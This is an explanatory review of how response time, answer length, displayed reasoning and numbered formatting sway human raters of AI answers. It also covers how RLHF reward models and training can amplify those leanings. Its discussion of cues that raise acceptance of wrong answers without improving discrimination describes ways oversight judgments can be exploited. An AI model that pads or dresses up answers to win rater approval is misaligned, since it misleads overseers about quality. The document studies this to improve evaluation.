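# Perceived effort cues in human preference and oversight judgments: how response time, length, visible reasoning and step-by-step formatting sway raters

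## What are perceived effort cues, and when do they distort a judgment?

People who rate AI systems' answers must often judge ones they could not have worked out themselves. For example, a high-school graduate might have to say whether a language model correctly answered a physics problem from a hard engineering entrance exam. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited people in this position, with enough schooling to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problem. Such a rater can still go by how long the answer took to arrive, how long it is, whether it shows the model's working, and whether it proceeds in numbered steps.

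Response time, length, visible reasoning and step-by-step formatting are perceived effort cues, which are visible signs that work went into an answer, whether or not the work improved it. Relying on such a cue can be reasonable, since careful work often produces better answers, but it can also lead a rater to accept a wrong answer because it looks laborious.

### From one judgment to a trained model

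Developers use these judgments to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's requests. They then collect preference data, which record which of two answers a rater chose, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly a rater would value an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

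*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that collects preference votes. A user types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user picks the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The designers chose comparisons over absolute scores because they saw no way to hold many thousands of strangers to one grading standard. Paid raters for AI developers make similar comparisons. Some early projects asked them how strongly they preferred one answer, on an eight-point scale, and then reduced the rating to a win or loss before training.

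To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability that A wins is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A about 73 wins in 100, and a lead of 2 gives about 88. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a question and its answer. Developers train it by minimising, over all recorded pairs, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice. The calculation doesn't include whether the chosen answer was true.

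The last step can magnify a slight lean among raters. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the training objective as the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that at the optimum, the probability of an answer equals its probability before this training multiplied by e^(r/β) and a constant for each question, where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose an answer with a cue wins about 57 votes in 100 against an otherwise identical answer without it, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.3. With β at 0.1, the model's odds of producing the version with the cue rather than the one without it rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. Real training runs need not reach the optimum, so this figure illustrates the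 mechanism and is not a forecast.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly without relying on a rater's impression. Raters' impressions still matter for the many tasks where no such program exists.

People make the same kind of judgment in oversight, when they read an AI system's output and decide whether to rely on it. A doctor may have to accept or reject a suggested diagnosis, and a programmer a proposed software change. An output wrongly judged correct goes straight into use, with no reward model in between. For both preference and oversight judgments, language models known as AI judges increasingly compare or check answers in place of human raters.

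### The four cues

Response latency is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer. Chat systems tend to display text while they are still generating it, so researchers also measure the time to first token, the wait until the first piece appears. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before they answer. Lambert, a practitioner, remarks that since these models arrived, a user can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, but offers no experiment to support this.

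Length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in an answer. Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge quickly.

A model's reasoning trace is the text it generates before its final answer. A product may show the trace in full, show a summary, or hide it, and displayed reasoning is whatever the reader sees of it. A trace can look like a careful solution without being a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

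Step-by-step layout covers numbered steps, headings and bullet points. The same argument can stand in one paragraph or in eight numbered lines.

These cues usually occur together. Lambert shows how two versions of Tülu 3 answer the question of what RLHF is. The version without preference training answers in plain paragraphs, while the version with it gives similar information at greater length, in numbered points under bold headings. Longer text also takes longer to generate, so length and latency rise together unless someone separates them. A study that only compares the answers people liked will therefore vary several cues at once.

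### Evidence, route or confound

A cue has three possible relationships to the quality of an answer. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if someone changed only the cue.

An effort cue is evidence of quality when the work behind an answer produces both the cue and the quality. For example, if a model gets more problems right when it computes for longer, the extra computation causes both the better answers and the longer wait. The wait itself has no effect on correctness. A rater who trusts this model's slower answers more will be right more often. But if a developer adds a ten-second pause to a finished answer, the answer doesn't improve, and response time becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

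A cue is a route to quality when it is part of what makes an answer useful to the reader. More work can produce a longer answer with more facts or a fuller explanation, which leaves the reader better informed. Cutting such an answer in half removes part of what made it good. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be legitimate to reward, since it may correspond to greater informativeness. Numbered steps can work the same way if they let a reader find the line where an argument breaks.

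A cue is a confound when it moves the judgment without a matching change in what the judgment is meant to measure. The path runs from the cue straight to the rating and bypasses quality altogether. Padding that repeats the question is an example, and so is the artificial pause. (Statisticians often reserve the word for a common cause of two variables. The wider sense is the useful one here.)

The same cue can play all three roles, sometimes within a single answer. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard case. It contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, but it is also associated with hedging, flattery, and the wordiness that models produce when they are uncertain. Under their strict definition, a feature is spurious if, among answers to the same question that agree on every other listed feature, its value makes no difference to the expected true quality. The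 definition is relative to a given collection of answers, so a feature can be spurious in one collection and relevant in another. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is often doubtful for layout because a ten-word answer has no room for eight numbered steps.

Training can turn a cue that was evidence of quality into a confound. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulation in which a hidden factor, the user's engagement, drives both the quality of an answer's content and its length, while preference depends on content alone. A reward model fitted in the ordinary way still puts weight on length. This is expected whenever a model measures content imperfectly, because length then helps to predict the part it missed. The weight does little harm on the original answers. But an optimiser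 can add words without changing the content, and each added word raises the reward by the length weight. Because the simulation assumes that length has no effect of its own on preference, it demonstrates a mechanism but cannot show how much of the real preference for long answers arises this way.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data identify the causal structure only partially. Many reward functions fit the same votes equally well, and collecting more votes of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. To separate the three roles, a developer needs evidence beyond the votes, such as an experiment that changes only the cue or a trustworthy record of which answers were correct.

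### Measuring persuasion and information

With such a record, a researcher can use signal detection theory to measure what a cue does. Psychologists developed the theory for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs of an AI system. For rating, the theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how likely it is to be right. This impression is stronger on average for correct answers, but some incorrect answers leave a stronger impression than some correct ones. The rater says "correct" whenever the impression passes a threshold.

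Two rates summarise the outcome. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that raters judge correct, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that they judge correct. Two further quantities follow from these, by the standard formulas that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out for a related problem:

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

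c = −½ [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that correct and wrong answers make on a rater. It is zero for a rater who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. Acceptance bias, c, is the position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the rater is generally ready to say "correct", and a positive c means the rater is reluctant to.

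In an invented example, raters judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. Without any cue, they accept 60 of the correct answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The table compares this baseline with two possible effects of adding a cue.

| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Cue persuades | 75 | 55 | 60% | 0.55 | −0.40 |
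| Cue informs | 75 | 40 | 67.5% | 0.93 | −0.21 |

When the cue persuades, raters approve fifteen more correct answers and fifteen more wrong ones, so acceptance rises while accuracy stays at 60%. The small increase in d′ comes from the curvature of the normal distribution and is far too small to establish with 200 judgments, since the standard error of each d′ is about 0.18. When the cue informs, raters approve fifteen more correct answers but no more wrong ones, so discrimination nearly doubles. Acceptance bias also shifts a little because raters say "correct" more often. A test using only correct answers would show approvals rising from 60 to 75 in both conditions and could not distinguish between them.

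Accuracy can also differ between groups of raters who are about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When correct and wrong answers are equally common, raters who accept 84% of the correct answers and 16% of the wrong ones are 84% accurate, while raters who accept 98% and 50% are 74% accurate. Both groups have a d′ of about 2, but the second has a much lower threshold for accepting an answer.

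Real raters can also lean towards rejection. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's advice contradicted a verdict people had already reached, they adopted the advice in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, meaning that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly reluctant to accept either. The reluctance may not carry over to the rater with the physics problem, who has no prior verdict to defend.

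A lenient threshold is not always a mistake. The AI in those datasets was right 77% of the time, and Berger and colleagues find that taking more of an AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes" and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. A cue that only shifts the threshold may happen to help a rater who is too strict, but it doesn't make that rater better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

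Some published studies, including *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, count catching an error as a hit, whereas the definitions above count accepting a correct answer as a hit. This difference leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Small samples are more likely to produce rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. A common correction adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of answers, so a rater who accepts all four correct answers gets a rate of 0.9 instead of 1.

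### Why a vote cannot settle the matter

Neither of the two acceptance rates can be calculated from preference votes, because a vote records which answer the rater preferred but not whether it was correct. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Both answers in a pair may be wrong.

In the invented example, raters who saw the informing cue approved 75 correct and 40 wrong answers, 115 in all. A weaker persuading cue might have led them to approve 68 correct and 47 wrong answers, which is also 115. Accuracy would be 67.5% in the first case and 60.5% in the second, but the approval totals alone don't show the difference. Votes have the same limitation because they don't record which answers are correct. If raters compare each answer with an otherwise identical one that lacks the cue, the version with the cue can win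 the same share of votes in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model will then give the cue the same positive score.

Leniency also takes a different form in comparisons, because a rater who must choose one of two answers cannot simply accept more of them. If a cue lowers the rater's threshold for accepting answers that have it, the rater will tend to favour whichever answer has the cue, and the effect should cancel when both answers have it or neither does. In the data, this looks like a real preference for quality. It may even be a real preference, but one unrelated to correctness, since a reader can enjoy a tidy layout without having a view on whether the answer is right. Liking an answer, believing it correct, and being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones are separate outcomes, and a vote measures the first most directly.

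Regression adjustment has the same problem. It estimates how much votes change with a cue and subtracts that amount, which may include quality that reached the reader through the cue. An experiment can do better if it keeps the content of the answers fixed, varies one cue, and scores the judgments against answers the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

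## Do people take a slower answer for a better one?

### Effort as a stand-in for quality

The main reason to expect people to rate a slower answer more highly comes from research on how they value human work. In 2004 the psychologists Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed that people use the effort behind an object as a rough guide to its quality, which they called the effort heuristic. They tested it on a poem, on paintings, and on medieval arms and armour. In the poem experiment, as the website Big Think recounts it, they told half the participants that the poem had taken four hours to write and the other half that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. In the painting experiment, participants judged two works by the same artist. Some were told that the first painting had taken longer and the rest that the second had, and both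 groups gave better ratings to the one they were told had taken longer. The effect was strongest when quality was difficult to judge by other means, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), a post on an economics blog. Quality is similarly difficult to judge for a rater who cannot check an answer.

Later evidence is mixed. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They reproduced the result for the paintings but not for the poem. Their revised attempt at the poem experiment, on the recruitment site Prolific, also gave mixed results, according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an index of replications. The results may differ because each participant compared two paintings with different times attached,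 while each reader of the poem saw only one time. If so, effort should sway a rater who compares two answers more than a user who reads one, but a single replication is too little to establish that.

People also don't always take effort as a good sign. In two experiments, Cho and Schwarz (2008, *Of great art and untalented artists*) prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Which belief they had in mind affected what they inferred from the artist's effort. Someone who believes good art takes talent can see long hours as a sign that the artist lacked it. Similarly, people could take a computer's long delay as a sign of careful work or of trouble with the task.

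The participants in these experiments heard how long an artist had worked, but did not have to wait themselves. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) studied actual waits in five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. Some versions of a site displayed the work in progress, such as the airlines it was searching. People sometimes preferred a site that showed its work while they waited over one that returned identical results at once.

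People valued the display itself. When the same display ran for 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more with it than without it at every length, but the value tended to fall as the wait grew, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *Worth the Wait?*. The number of sites the service actually searched made no difference. The labor illusion therefore gives a reason to expect people to credit visible work, such as a displayed reasoning trace, but little reason to expect them to credit a blank pause.

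### Slow people and slow algorithms

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked whether people interpret a machine's response time the same way they interpret a person's. They ran seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In a typical study, participants imagined being a sales officer who had to consult either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. They saw a sales forecast, read that it had arrived "immediately" or "after a long pause", and rated its accuracy on a seven-point scale.

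In the third study, 486 participants rated the colleague's forecasts as more accurate when they came slowly, and the algorithm's as slightly less accurate. The colleague's average accuracy rating rose from 3.34 for fast forecasts to 4.85 for slow ones, while the algorithm's fell from 4.91 to 4.69.

Efendić and colleagues explain the difference through perceived task difficulty. They build on a 2014 paper by Kupor and colleagues, who found that people think better of a decision when someone gave it more thought, but only if the decision was hard. In their third study, 81% of participants called sales forecasting difficult for a human, and 79% called it easy for an algorithm. Participants took a slow response as a sign of greater effort from both the colleague and the algorithm. Greater perceived effort went with higher rated accuracy for the colleague but was unrelated to rated accuracy for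 the algorithm.

This account explains why people don't rate an algorithm higher for being slow, but not fully why they rate it lower, because effort that people ignore should leave the rating unchanged. Efendić and colleagues speculate that a slow algorithm may seem buggy, and leave that for others to test.

Two further experiments, with 100 participants each, varied the difficulty of the prediction. Participants read that the prediction was based on either nine or ten valid pieces of information, making it easy, or only one or two, making it very difficult. When the prediction was difficult, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate in both experiments. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one experiment and showed no effect of speed in the other. This pattern did not differ detectably between the human and the algorithm, but with about 50 people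 per group, the experiments had little chance of detecting a difference.

The results support difficulty as a partial explanation. In both experiments, participants still judged the human's predictions more favorably overall when they were slow, but not the algorithm's, even though they had read the same statements about difficulty for both. In a supplementary study, however, participants who read that the forecaster had average expertise rated slow predictions as more accurate whether a human or an algorithm had made them. People evidently don't always think a slower algorithm is worse.

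People also penalized slow algorithms when money was at stake. In the seventh study, 200 participants saw an algorithm's forecasts for twelve English football matches, each with a response time of roughly one to three seconds (fast) or 11 to 13 seconds (slow). The researchers had assigned these times at random, so they gave no clue to which forecasts were right. Each participant picked three forecasts and earned a small bonus for each correct one. Of the 600 picks, 381, or 63.5%, went to fast forecasts. American participants, who knew less about the English league, picked fast forecasts 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for British participants. This fits the earlier finding that people rely more on effort when they have little else to judge by, although here they treated slowness as a bad sign.

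People seem to have marked slow forecasts down rather than marking fast ones up. In one study, participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague. The average was 3.48 after a fast forecast, 3.90 after a slow one, and 3.54 in a separate group that heard nothing about speed. In another study, each participant saw only fast or only slow forecasts. Participants rated fast forecasts higher in quality, and the gap grew from 0.44 points on the first forecast to 0.78 on the twelfth, so people became less forgiving of a slow algorithm as they used it.

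All seven studies are limited because participants read about the delay instead of experiencing it. The phrase "after an extensive delay" suggests that the delay was worth mentioning, but a person who watches a blinking cursor for the same time may hardly notice it.

A delay can also give people time to reflect on an answer. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, were interested in this possibility for algorithm-assisted decisions such as parole. Their title most naturally means that people judged the algorithm's accuracy better, not that they rated it higher, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with what Efendić and colleagues found. Someone who uses the wait to think may become more critical of a wrong output. In signal detection terms, such a delay raises discrimination, whereas a delay that makes every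 output look more carefully prepared shifts acceptance bias. The two effects can occur together, and an average rating cannot separate them.

### Waiting for a chatbot

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on the delay before a chatbot's reply. The analysis covered 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant worked on three tasks with GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Some did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan or filling a gap in an article, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist.

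The researchers randomly assigned each participant a time to first token of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Their server held back the model's output until the assigned time had passed, then released it at a fixed 25 tokens per second. The screen showed a pulsing cursor during the wait, with no message about the model "thinking". After all three tasks, participants rated the assistant's responses as a whole on seven qualities, each on a seven-point scale.

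| Rating (out of 7) | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Usefulness | 6.19 | 6.44 | no significant difference from either |

Participants rated the responses as less thoughtful after a two-second wait than after a nine- or 20-second wait, and as less useful after two seconds than after nine. Neither rating was higher after 20 seconds than after nine. The differences between two and nine seconds were modest, at roughly 0.3 standard deviations for both ratings.

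The delay had no significant effect on the other five ratings. Two of these, trust in the information and agreement that the responses showed "a correct grasp of the task's meaning and context", came closest to measuring belief in an answer. The other three were clarity, relevance and whether the responses met expectations. Testing seven ratings also raises the chance of a false positive. Under a strict correction for seven tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, the result for thoughtfulness is borderline (p = 0.007) and the one for usefulness (p = 0.028) is no longer significant.

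About 27% of the two-second group, 66% of the nine-second group and 82% of the 20-second group reported noticing a delay. Of these 140 people, about 31% described the delay in their comments as the AI thinking or processing, 45% said it had little or no effect on them, and another 14% wondered about technical problems such as a poor connection. The experiment gives some support, at least for thoughtfulness, to Lambert's remark that a model can seem less intelligent if it replies too fast.

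The university's own account claims more than the data support. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* quotes Tan as saying that a short pause can make "the same response feel more thoughtful and useful". But participants did not all see the same responses, because GPT-4o wrote each one live in reply to whatever the participant had typed. Random assignment should even out the differences on average, so the delay can still be the cause of the higher ratings, but it could have acted partly by changing the conversations themselves. One participant in the 20-second group reported putting as much information as possible into each prompt to avoid another wait, and a fuller prompt may get a better answer. The number of prompts did not change with the delay, but the count doesn't measure their quality.

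Exclusions weaken the random assignment somewhat. Of 303 otherwise eligible participants, the researchers removed 63, about a fifth, because their median wait exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%. This limit allowed an overrun of only 0.4 seconds in the two-second group but four seconds in the 20-second group. A person's actual wait can depend on their connection or the length of their conversation, so the rule may have removed different kinds of people from different groups. The final groups had 79, 80 and 81 people, but their similar size does not guarantee that they were alike in other ways.

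The experiment measured how thoughtful and useful the answers seemed. Nobody judged them against a known solution, and slogans and career advice have none, so the results cannot show whether waiting made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Delay in preference votes

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyzes votes from ordinary chat use. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, runs a chat service that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are using with an unnamed one. Its analysts fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and added terms for the differences in length, formatting and loading time between the two answers. The loading-time term was positive, so the slower answer tended to get more votes when the other terms were held fixed.

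Scale AI doesn't report a coefficient for loading time, but it reports how each model's score and rank change after the adjustment. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. The faster version without extended thinking dropped from second to fourth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. These shifts may look larger than they are, because a model's rank depends on how many others clearly outperform it. When several models have similar scores, a small change can move one by several places. With all three controls applied, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell only from second to third.

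Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply. It also acknowledges that factors missing from its statistical model could explain the association, and answer quality may be one of them. In its data, the versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the versions without it on harder questions, where some slower answers probably won because they were better. The positive association alone doesn't show whether users responded to the delay or to the answer.

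Chen and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They analysed votes from compar:IA, a public French Ministry of Culture website where visitors compare two anonymous models. When a model's provider is busy, all of that model's answers slow down, whatever the question. They therefore used the average slowness of a model's answers to other visitors on the same day to isolate delays unrelated to the visitor's own question.

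Slower answers had no detectable advantage across 80,205 votes. The estimated effect of doubling the wait on an answer's chance of winning was slightly negative (95% interval: −5.4 to +1.4 percentage points), which rules out a large advantage for slower answers. The method assumes that congestion affects votes only through the delay. This may not hold exactly, because models produced somewhat less reasoning text on congested days.

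Longer waits did discourage visitors from continuing, an effect that can't be measured by a vote between two slow answers. For each doubling of the wait, visitors became about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23.1%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations.

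A second comparison on compar:IA found a much larger effect, with the faster answers doing worse. In March 2026 the site began storing some answers to repeated questions to save money. When a visitor asked a question that a model had answered recently, the site randomly either showed a stored answer or requested a new one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it. Stored answers typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, while new ones took a median of 4.3 seconds.

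Visitors tended to vote against stored answers, which appeared at once. Stored answers won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score about 1.3 lower. Chen and colleagues had such votes for 265 texts shown both ways. The same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, so differences between the texts don't explain the result.

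Visitors could also attach labels to their votes. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete and seven points more likely to call it incorrect than when the same text appeared gradually. This is the closest any of the chatbot studies comes to showing an effect on perceived correctness. But the labels were optional and chosen along with the vote, so visitors may have used them to justify a choice they had already made.

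These votes also don't show that people rewarded effort. An answer that appears all at once is faster, but the reader can't follow it line by line as it is generated. It may be harder to take in, or may look like a stock reply. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025), in which the same texts received slightly higher quality ratings when displayed just above normal reading speed than at other speeds. Participants also found that pace the most comfortable, which suggests that ease of reading plays some part. The questions on compar:IA were also unusual, because the site could only reuse an answer if several people had asked the same thing. The ten most common questions accounted for 62% of the answers in this comparison, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France.

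Such effects matter directly for a leaderboard, because a model loses votes when its answers appear in a less favourable way. They affect training less directly, because a reward model receives only the text of an answer, not the time it took to arrive. Delay can therefore bias a reward model only through features of the text that correlate with delay. For example, if raters favour slow answers and slow answers tend to be long, the reward model will learn to favour length.

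### Can task difficulty reconcile the studies?

The studies varied different parts of a wait and asked people for different judgments.

| Study | What varied | Effect of a slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues, human forecaster | Stated response time | Higher rated accuracy |
| Efendić and colleagues, algorithm | Stated response time | Slightly lower rated accuracy in most studies |
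| Tan and colleagues | Actual delay before the first words | More thoughtful and useful; no change in trust |
| Scale AI | Naturally occurring loading time | More votes, but quality may differ too |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Time until the answer was complete | No detectable change in votes |
| Chen and colleagues, stored answers | Gradual or immediate display | More votes for gradual display |

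Perceived difficulty may explain why the results for algorithms and chatbots differ. Efendić and colleagues predicted that slowness would improve people's opinion of an algorithm on tasks they consider difficult for it. A sales forecast looks like a calculation, which people expect a computer to do instantly, while advising a friend on a career may seem harder for a machine. People's expectations may also have changed since 2020, because chatbots now offer modes labelled "thinking" that are slow by design. Users who have learned that these modes give better answers may take any delay as a sign of a better answer, even one caused by a busy server.

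The evidence for this explanation is thin. Tan and colleagues didn't ask participants how difficult the tasks were for an AI, or compare people who believed the model was deliberating with people who didn't. The effect of delay also did not differ detectably between creation and advice tasks. The comments about thinking came only from participants who had noticed a delay and were then asked how it had influenced their judgment. That question can prompt people to give an explanation that played no part in their original rating.

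Much of the conflict disappears when perceived effort and credibility are considered separately. Efendić and colleagues asked directly about an algorithm's effort and found that people took a slow response as a sign of more work. The higher thoughtfulness ratings in the chatbot experiment suggest the same. But slowness did not generally make either machine more credible. Trust in the chatbot's information stayed about the same, and the rated accuracy of the algorithm's forecasts usually fell a little, though it rose for difficult predictions and for forecasters of average expertise. On present evidence, a pause can make a chatbot's answer look more considered, but there is little sign that it makes people believe the answer more.

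People on compar:IA didn't reward slowness, which is also compatible with the laboratory result. Tan and colleagues delayed the first words and kept the writing speed constant. On compar:IA, the two answers appeared together once both models had started, so neither could look more thoughtful by starting later. Congestion could mainly affect how long each answer took to finish after that. People may give credit for a pause before an answer but not for slow writing, though no experiment here varied the two separately.

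### What would a test of correctness need?

To test whether delay makes people accept wrong answers, researchers would need answers known to be right or wrong, on questions participants cannot easily solve. They would show each answer with every delay, so that the wait carried no information about the answer. Participants would judge whether the answer was correct before saying how much they liked it. The researchers could then compare, across delays, how well participants told right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accepted answers overall. To avoid the problem with exclusions, they should analyse all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whatever delay each one actually experienced.

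Such an experiment would also have to separate the effect of what the delay signals from the effect of having more time to think. One condition could show the answer at once but lock the response buttons for as long as the other participants wait. If discrimination improves equally in both conditions, the extra time to think is probably the reason. As another check, Chen and colleagues propose telling half the readers that software sets the pace independently of the model's work. If the delay affects those readers less, people were probably inferring effort from it. Asking readers how difficult each question is for an AI would also test the explanation of Efendić and colleagues. A developer who only wants unbiased ratings can simply equalise the delays.

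The sample would have to be large. Suppose raters accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in the earlier invented example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in d′ between two delays, researchers would need about 1,260 judgments of correct answers and another 1,260 of wrong ones at each delay. This assumes the judgments are independent. If each rater judges many answers, they will usually need more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

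## Do raters take longer answers for better ones, and what does training do with that?

Unlike response time, length is part of the text, so a reward model can learn to reward it directly. The harm from this depends on whether people vote for longer answers because they like them, because they believe them, or because the answers are better.

### Length in human preference data

Chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones in the human preference datasets below, but the gap ranges from trivial to substantial. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured the gap in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, measured it in their own dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five people.

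| Dataset | Chosen answers (characters) | Rejected answers (characters) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 956 | 940 | 1.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | 3.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general | 1,803 | 1,659 | 8.7% |
| HelpSteer3, science and maths | 1,785 | 1,614 | 10.6% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 2,285 | 1,914 | 19.4% |

The tiny gap in HH-RLHF may understate the preference for longer answers. Oprea and Bâra's printed examples contain whole conversations, with most of the text identical in the chosen and rejected versions. If their averages include this shared text, the 16-character difference comes entirely from the text that differs. For a final reply of 300 characters, that would be a gap of about 5%.

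*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) compares the top answer with the runner-up for 3,200 questions from OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked several answers to each question. The top answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083. In the other 223, the lengths were within ten words of each other. The longer answer ranked higher in about 64% of the pairs with a clear difference in length.

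None of these figures shows that length caused the votes. Wang and colleagues took their answers from 17 models of very different sizes, and stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better. They also asked code raters to check for enough explanatory comments, which make answers longer, so the instructions may account for part of the 19.4% gap. A different company annotated the multilingual subset, and some of its questions came from a different source, so its small gap doesn't show that speakers of other languages care less about length.

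### Belief in longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people believe an answer more when its explanation is longer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

In the experiment on length, 179 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and another saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

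For each question, the researchers had the model write nine explanations, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The third length, about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated certainty. Each participant saw one version per question, and the researchers balanced the versions across participants so that neither length nor stated certainty indicated which answers were right.

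Participants gave the highest probabilities to answers with long explanations, lower ones to answers with short explanations, and the lowest to answers with the briefest explanations. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short against briefest. Values above 10 count as strong evidence that a difference exists, but they don't measure how large it is.

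Longer explanations made participants readier to accept an answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a participant rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These values correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.14 and 0.25. The Bayes factor was 0.23, moderate evidence that the two versions did not differ.

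Discrimination was probably low partly because the models' statements of certainty were uninformative by design. A separate group of 122 participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. Discrimination also improved in a reanalysis of the main experiment that kept only the ratings where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. The wording of an explanation can therefore help people judge an answer even when extra length doesn't.

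The models wrote the long explanations separately from the short ones and included more argument in them, so participants may have responded to the argument rather than the number of words. But participants were not good at checking it. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might have used the extra detail to find errors, though participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at doing so.

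### How much of the preference is deserved

Longer answers can deserve more votes, because a question with several parts takes more space to answer fully. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research, finds that models with longer answers tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. A rater who knew no law could use length alone to rank these models by accuracy reasonably well.

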